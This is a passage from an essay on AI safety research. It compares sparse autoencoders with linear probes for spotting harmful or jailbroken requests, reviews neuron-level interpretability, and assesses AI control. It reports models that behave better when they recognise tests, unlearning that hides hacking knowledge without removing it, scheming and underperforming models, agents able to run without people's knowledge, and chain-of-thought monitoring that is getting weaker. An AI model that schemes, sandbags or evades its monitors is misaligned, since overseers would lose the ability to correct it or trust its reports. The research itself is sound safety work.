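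### Autoencoders against a simple probe

The team then chose a test that autoencoders could fail, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in 2025. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B, a chat model with nine billion parameters. Some requests were disguised with jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards).

The competitor was a linear probe, one of the simplest tools available. It computes a weighted sum of the activations, using weights learned from labelled examples, and classifies the request as harmful if the sum is above a threshold. Smith and colleagues expected it to do well on familiar kinds of request. But because it can use every activation, it might also rely on accidental patterns in the examples, so they predicted that a probe restricted to a few autoencoder features would do better on unfamiliar kinds.

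The probes were trained on 4,046 requests and tested on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some requests only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The linear probe scored a harmful request from the unfamiliar set higher than a harmless one about 99.9% of the time. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features did very well on familiar requests but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

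Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored only about 0.002 lower than the original probe on familiar requests, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoders seem to have lost information that mattered mainly in new situations, which worry safety researchers most.

Autoencoders did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples included questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

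*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes similar tests on many more datasets, under conditions where clean features should help most, such as scarce data or unreliable labels. Autoencoders sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers said that they had wanted autoencoders to win, and that promising results had repeatedly disappeared once they found a stronger method for comparison.

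Méloux and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment that applied the idea of the saliency checks to autoencoders trained on language models with random weights. Researchers often score an autoencoder's features automatically. They show an AI model some texts that activate a feature, ask it to write an explanation, and measure how well the explanation predicts the feature's activity on other texts. Features from the random models scored about as well as those from trained models. This may be because text has a lot of structure and a random network preserves much of it. A feature that responds to one particular word is easy to explain even if the network has learned nothing.

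If a good average score is about equally likely whether or not a model has learned anything, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it is almost no evidence that researchers have found the concepts the model uses. Still, some features of trained models clearly come from learning.

### What defenders of autoencoders replied

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who had led the first of the hidden-objective audits, thought the probe comparison tested the wrong claim, one about classifiers. He argued that even if an autoencoder split a model's activations perfectly into concepts, a classifier limited to a few of those concepts might not generalize any better. In his view, the result was no stronger evidence against autoencoders than against interpretability in general.

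One commenter added that the model might have its own concept, close to harmful intent but not identical to it. A probe trained on human labels would find the human concept, while a good autoencoder would find the model's concept, which could be more useful for predicting what the model does.

Google DeepMind's researchers answered that they had never relied on this experiment alone. Several attempts at other practical tasks had also failed, autoencoders had many known defects, and most of the successes seemed contrived. They thought that if the technique was as good as people had hoped, it shouldn't be so hard to find a use for it. They cut back their work on autoencoders but kept them as a tool for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

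Marks agreed that people who had hoped for "enumerative safety" should change their minds. Enumerative safety is the plan to list everything a model represents and check that nothing on the list is dangerous, so it depends on the list being complete. Marks had never expected a complete list. He thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough and partial versions should be useful already.

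He put only about 35% of its expected value in discovering unsuspected problems. He saw more value in cases where nobody can collect the data to train a probe. For example, a model might tell people what it believes, or what it thinks they believe. Both produce the same answers whenever people are right, so examples that people can label correctly don't distinguish them. A researcher who could see the two mechanisms inside the model might be able to switch one off.

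Marks and his colleagues removed the gender features from a classifier that guessed people's occupations partly from their gender. They didn't need examples that separated gender from occupation. But somebody later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepted that this showed the task was easier than he had thought, and he became less confident that the method would work on a harder one.

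Researchers still use autoencoders, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) described them as a valuable tool. But the 2025 results weakened the hope that autoencoders would reveal a complete set of true concepts.

### Returning to individual neurons

All this work was based on the assumption that individual neurons could not be interpreted. Nick Cammarata, who helped find the original evidence for superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that he and much of the field had misread that evidence. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

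The best-known evidence came from InceptionV1, where a car detector seemed to spread its signal across several unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had taken this to mean that the network stored the car in a pattern that later neurons would read. When Cammarata reexamined the case, he found no later neuron that read the pattern, and he knows of no second published example. His new explanation for the neuron that responded to cats and cars is that it detects a V shape common to both, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

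He also retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with design improvements that engineers had since introduced for other reasons. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been readable, but 99–100% of those in the retrained network's last layer were. If the original had been mixing concepts because it had too few neurons, retraining it at the same size shouldn't have fixed this. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had neurons for broad concepts, such as cars of any kind, and the large ones had neurons for particular types of car.

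Estimates for language models have changed just as much. In 2023 the typical neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for readability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata now counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many of the extra jobs seem to have grown out of the first. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

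These figures depend on how strong an activation must be to count, and on what counts as one job. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, thought people understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because you can know what most of a model's parts respond to and still not know how the model works.

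*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a later companion study from Goodfire, tested the claim in more measurable ways on a 35-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its neurons for each piece of text. Switching off the weakest 92% of the activations studied raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, an AI judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison with random text made the task easier. Researchers could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which is a much harder test to pass by accident. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have more than one unrelated function.

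Other groups found similar evidence. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons can describe a model's computations with about as few components as autoencoder features can. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron fires for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated, but in both cases it adds the name "John" to the output. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

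Superposition, the obstacle that shaped the field for years, was probably overstated, at least for individual neurons. The false-alarm rate in the updating formula accounts for mistakes like this, but they also make other obstacles less likely to be found, because people tend to stop looking once they accept one. Most researchers moved from neurons to autoencoders, so they spent less time looking for other problems with neuron-based approaches. If superposition turns out not to be a serious problem, the absence of other known obstacles will be weaker evidence for these approaches than it would have been after years of scrutiny.

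Superposition may also survive in another form. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies the connections between a model's components. Even if every component has a clear meaning, they all communicate through a channel with far fewer dimensions than there are components. Two components that are never active together can therefore appear strongly connected, and someone reading the network like a computer program would see links that do nothing useful. The researchers could examine these links in detail only because they had trained a model with a single layer.

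### Whether the neuron findings hold in larger models

Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each piece of text, the study counted how many neurons a model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of conventional models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew faster than the share fell, so the number of neurons needed increased.

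| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The falling share suggests that larger models don't become more tangled. The rising count means that each step of a larger model takes more explaining, and no person can read 286,000 neurons for every word. AI systems might, but then people have to trust the systems' descriptions. The number of unexplained poles also grows. If 3% of the poles in a model are unexplained, a model with a million poles has 30,000 places where a scan could miss something.

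Cammarata reports similar readability in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but his audits are preliminary. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that outsiders can't tell whether the findings apply to companies' unpublished designs, but expects that at least some do. Researchers have trained autoencoders on very large models, but the comparison with probes of harmful intent used a single model of nine billion parameters, so the gap between the two methods may differ in size in a much larger model.

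Readable neurons are also not yet better safety tools than trained methods. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used no labelled examples to choose neurons for detecting harmful text. These neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods, and the neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had planted.

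Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, then check that it fails questions on the subject. The same study found a reason to distrust this check, because most of the unlearning methods that Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide knowledge of hacking rather than remove it.

### How much to expect from interpretability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known optimistic case in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped that researchers would eventually give models something like a brain scan, with a high chance of finding problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Recent progress had convinced him that the field was on the right track, and Anthropic aimed to be able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He feared that very powerful AI might arrive first, and wanted companies and governments to put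 more effort into interpretability.

Amodei also wanted developers to keep these scans separate from training. If developers train a model until a tool stops finding deception, they may teach it to deceive in a way the tool can't detect. A clean scan would then be weak evidence that the model isn't deceptive, even if the tool was very good before that training.

Nanda had hoped for full understanding too, but by 2025 he no longer expected interpretability to find deception reliably. Wiblin, who interviewed him that year, said Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying that models are too messy for researchers ever to understand enough of them to give robust guarantees. But Amodei's goal was to detect most problems, while Nanda was denying that anyone could rule out all of them. They may disagree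 less about what the tools can find than about how much finding nothing should reassure people.

His team at Google DeepMind listed several open problems with the more ambitious goal. Autoencoders make large errors that show no sign of going away. If researchers switch off one part of a network to see what it does, other parts may compensate and hide its role. Modern AI agents work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so even a full account of a single step would explain only a small part of what they do. The team didn't rule out that more time and money would solve these problems. It now prefers to start with a practical task, try the simplest method and build something more complicated only if that fails.

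One of its examples is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity linked to that recognition, and when they subtracted it while the model was running, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind's team warned that in such work it is hard to be sure a change in behaviour isn't a side effect of tampering with the model. Still, the 0% rate had clearly been poor evidence, and researchers discovered this without understanding most of what was going on inside the model.

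Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Its main aim used to be a full account of how networks work, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as explaining why a model misbehaved and catching bad intentions that the model doesn't write down. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so people can learn less by reading what it writes.

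Both teams have good reasons for the change, but it is also a retreat from the original goal, the kind Lakatos criticized in Carnap. Success at monitoring and diagnosis would not show that anyone can certify a model as free of dangerous goals.

Nanda told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that developers need a portfolio of methods, including simple probes, each of which adds some confidence. He said that if developers get the early stages right, they could be pretty confident that a system isn't sabotaging them, which might or might not let them be more confident in the next generation.

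## AI control and testers who find no failure

Developers who use AI control try to make sure that a model couldn't achieve a dangerous goal, even if nobody can show that it doesn't have one. *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, a 2024 essay from Redwood Research, which has led work on the approach, argues that AI companies need safeguards that prevent unacceptable outcomes even if a model deliberately tries to defeat them. Careful companies similarly limit the damage that a few disloyal employees could do, because they can't be certain that everyone is loyal.

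The main worry is scheming, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend and hides this from them. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, split the risk into three factors:

P(disaster from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(disaster, if it schemes)

Alignment work mostly tries to make a model less likely to scheme, while control tries to make scheming less likely to get past the safeguards. Suppose a model is certainly capable of scheming, has a 20% chance of doing so, and would then get past the safeguards 5% of the time. The risk that it schemes successfully is 1%. If the developers have misjudged the model and it is certain to scheme, that risk rises only to 5%.

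People estimate the third factor by playing the adversary. Balesni and colleagues describe a process in which one team defends the safeguards, another proposes and tests ways a model could cause an unacceptable outcome, and a judge rules on whether each proposal is fair and serious. The process ends when the attackers have no proposals left that the judge accepts. It is much like Christiano's game of builder and breaker, but with experiments. A control argument rests on little besides failed attacks, whereas debate also has theorems to support it.

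### What the testers have to be like

The testers must be at least as good as the model at finding ways past the safeguards, or their failure wouldn't imply that the model would fail too. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) requires only that testers be "sufficiently competitive" with the model, but for a related argument, that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even without safeguards. Balesni and colleagues knew of no reliable way to show that testers are more capable than the model. They thought it plausible at the time because testers can learn from failed attempts, while a model that fails will probably get caught. Testers can also know more about the safeguards and take more time. But these advantages come from the testers' position, and a sufficiently skilled model could overcome them.

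The testers must also try as hard as the model would, even though every serious flaw they find may delay a product. Balesni and colleagues suggest paying testers more for finding worse flaws, giving them no shares in the company and bringing in outsiders. Even outsiders may have limited independence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's reasoning using only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Testers also use the model itself to carry out their ideas, so if it deliberately does badly, the safeguards will look stronger than they are.

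The tests must resemble real use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. This argument concerns inability, but it also relies on tests to support a claim about deployment. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model doesn't reliably show the relevant abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks them in deployment.

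They also questioned DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, though no one was hiding anything. Testers who look only for very skilled deception could miss harm that doesn't require deception.

Finally, a test that finds no failure covers only one model with one set of safeguards, and its result may not hold over time even for that combination. Balesni and colleagues point out that human reviewers grow less vigilant when nothing happens for a long time, and that a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards.

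A stronger model needs new tests. According to Barrett and colleagues, the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro was based on the assumption that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, no model developed before the next scheduled tests would reach the higher, critical level of capability that the threshold is meant to signal. They objected that the developer would meanwhile be working to improve some of the same abilities, because those abilities make products more useful. They wanted the safety case to specify what observation would invalidate it.

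Some organizations now limit how long their assessments are meant to apply. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, includes its period of validity in the title and calls for regular reassessment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes aviation-level rigor in safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

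### When the model outgrows the testers

Rank the possible weaknesses in a set of safeguards by the skill needed to exploit them. The testers can find weaknesses up to level t, and the model can exploit them up to level m. Suppose there is one weakness within the model's reach, equally likely to be at any level from 0 to m. If r is the chance that the test conditions include this weakness, and b is the chance that testers capable of finding it try hard enough to do so, then

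d = b × r × min(1, t/m)

Each of the first three premises supplies one factor. While m is no greater than t, the last factor is 1. Once the model overtakes the testers, d falls in proportion to t/m, even if the testers work as well as before and still find nothing.

If b × r is 0.9 and people thought before the test that the safeguards had a 70% chance of holding, the updating formula gives these results for the same clean record.

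| Model's level compared with the testers' | d | Chance that the safeguards hold |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.90 | 96% |
| 1.5 times | 0.60 | 85% |
| 2 times | 0.45 | 81% |
| 3 times | 0.30 | 77% |
| 10 times | 0.09 | 72% |

More testing by the same people would help little. At twice the testers' level, they cannot find half of the possible weaknesses, so the blind share is at least 0.5. Even unlimited testing could then raise the 70% to at most 82%.

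The table also overstates the chance that the safeguards hold against stronger models. These models can exploit more weaknesses, so the starting estimate should be lower for them. If it fell from 70% to 50% for a model at twice the testers' level, the same tests without a failure would leave a 65% chance that the safeguards hold.

Nobody has a scale for measuring t and m, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the change. Redwood Research wrote that if control tests put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, the actual risk is probably more like 5% to 20%, because the tests themselves may have failed. If the chance of catastrophe were 50% when the tests had failed, those figures would correspond to a roughly 8% to 39% chance that they had failed.

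### The case for control

Redwood Research doesn't claim that control works on arbitrarily powerful systems. It distinguishes three thresholds: when AI could cause a catastrophe if nobody stops it, when AI is useful enough to greatly reduce the risk from later systems, and when AI becomes impossible to control. Its central bet is that AI will cross the first two thresholds before the third. In the period between, developers could use controlled systems for safety research, including how to align later systems.

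Simple arithmetic suggests they wouldn't need to leave this range quickly. Suppose people would need 30 years of research to make all earlier safety work obsolete, and setting up the safeguards would take three months. With AI that speeds up research 30 times, the total is a year and three months. With AI that speeds it up 3,000 times, the research takes about four days, but the safeguards still take three months. The far more powerful system saves only about a year, and may be much more dangerous. Competition could still cut the period short. Redwood Research thought a company building more powerful AI as fast as it could might have an uncontrollable system less than a year after its first transformatively useful one.

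Control is also easier to test than alignment. However well a model behaves, it may be doing so to appear aligned, but testers don't need to know its goals to study whether it could defeat a safeguard. They can test the actual model a company plans to use, count the failures, improve the safeguards and test again. Catching the model trying to defeat a safeguard counts as a success, because this would give developers clear evidence of a serious problem and more reason to stop.

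METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running on a small scale without people's knowledge. This was a poor result for the companies' safeguards, but it makes a future clean result from the same assessors more believable, because it shows that their assessments can find problems.

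The assumption that early models won't be capable enough to defeat control looks less secure than it did in 2024. Redwood Research accepted that control would probably fail against a model "wildly superhuman" at hacking, persuasion or manipulating scientific results. It thought the first very useful systems were unlikely to be like that, because the pattern of AI abilities had so far resembled that of humans, though it had few cases to go on. In 2026, AI models found cryptographic weaknesses that specialists had missed for decades. Their skill far exceeded that of human experts in a field close to hacking, though this doesn't show that they could defeat a company's safeguards.

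Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) noted in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that control arguments had no well-established methods and had not been stress-tested in the real world, unlike the simpler argument that a model is too weak to do serious harm. They added that the stakes will be higher by the time developers depend on control.

### Wentworth's criticism

Even if all the premises hold, control might address only a small part of the risk. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues this in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). He expects most of the danger to come from superintelligent systems built later. Supporters of control hope that early systems will work out how to align those later ones. Wentworth thinks this is most likely to fail because the early systems produce "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong.

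Even without scheming, an early system might tell researchers that their favourite ideas will work, because training has rewarded answers that people like. Nobody can safely check a method for aligning a superintelligence by building one, so the developers would believe they had a solution and go ahead. Many researchers put the chance of successful scheming by early systems at 2–20%. Wentworth found that range sensible but thought most of the total risk lay elsewhere.

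Control tests are no evidence against this kind of failure, because they are designed to detect deliberate harm, and a model that gives bad advice unintentionally would pass them. One commenter asked whether people could gain confidence by watching the same systems solve problems that are easy to check. Wentworth replied that he expected real breakthroughs in those fields and slop in alignment, since human judges have predictable biases and training teaches models to appeal to them. The mathematical results of 2026 fit his prediction of breakthroughs, but his prediction about alignment is hard to test because the people judging the work would have those same biases.

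Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research called the post a reasonable account of control's limitations. He didn't think it justified giving control less than about 20% of safety research effort, because stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research seemed robustly good to him. He wrote that control "isn't a complete game plan". He counted getting useful research from models as part of the control problem only if the models are scheming, so he wasn't offering control as a remedy for Wentworth's main scenario.

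Other replies under *The Case Against AI Control Research* disputed the scenario. One defender of control hoped to hand safety work to trustworthy AI systems capable enough to replace human researchers but well short of superintelligent, which may be much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly. Another suggested that controlled systems could produce convincing evidence of danger, so that people slow down. A third feared the opposite, that control would prevent minor disasters and so remove the warnings people need.

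One commenter used made-up numbers to compare spending on control with spending on alignment. Suppose early systems carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 99% risk, so humanity has a 0.9% chance of surviving both. Spending a billion dollars on control halves the first risk and raises that chance to 0.95%. Spending the billion on alignment instead cuts the second risk to 98% and raises the chance to 1.8%. The commenter concluded that both were worth funding. But on these figures, alignment spending increases the chance of survival by 18 times as much, which supports Wentworth's view of how to spend the next dollar. The comparison assumes that a dollar buys equal progress on either problem, whereas Redwood Research considers control much more tractable.

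Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their disagreement without debating it. They differ over how likely early systems are to scheme, and how hard that would be to fix compared with other problems. Much of what they say is compatible, because control could keep early systems from doing deliberate harm while developers still use those systems' mistaken advice to build something they can't control. So even if finding no failures in control were good evidence that it works, that would support only one part of the larger plan.

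### Older results and harder monitoring

Many safeguards depend on monitors, which are often AI models that review another model's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's pre-deployment tests of frontier models, many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

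This makes older test results weaker evidence about new models, though it doesn't make them wrong about the models they covered. If a monitor catches less, people should start with a lower estimate of the probability that the safeguards will hold. This can also weaken the test, because one way to check that a model isn't deliberately underperforming is to read its reasoning. Balesni and colleagues accept this check only for models that can't hide reasoning about underperforming. If a model can hide it, the same procedure has a lower d than it used to, however skilled the testers are.

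Suppose the starting estimate that the safeguards will hold falls from 70% to 60%, and d falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The chance that they will hold, given a clean test, then falls from 96% to 79%.

The decline will probably continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, used two imperfect indicators of how well people can monitor a model through its written reasoning, and concluded that such monitoring will get harder as models become more intelligent. It also calls the ability to monitor models a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases. A developer could use such indicators to set the expiry condition that Barrett and colleagues asked for, so that the clean record lapses when a new model scores below a stated level, even if the next round of tests isn't due.
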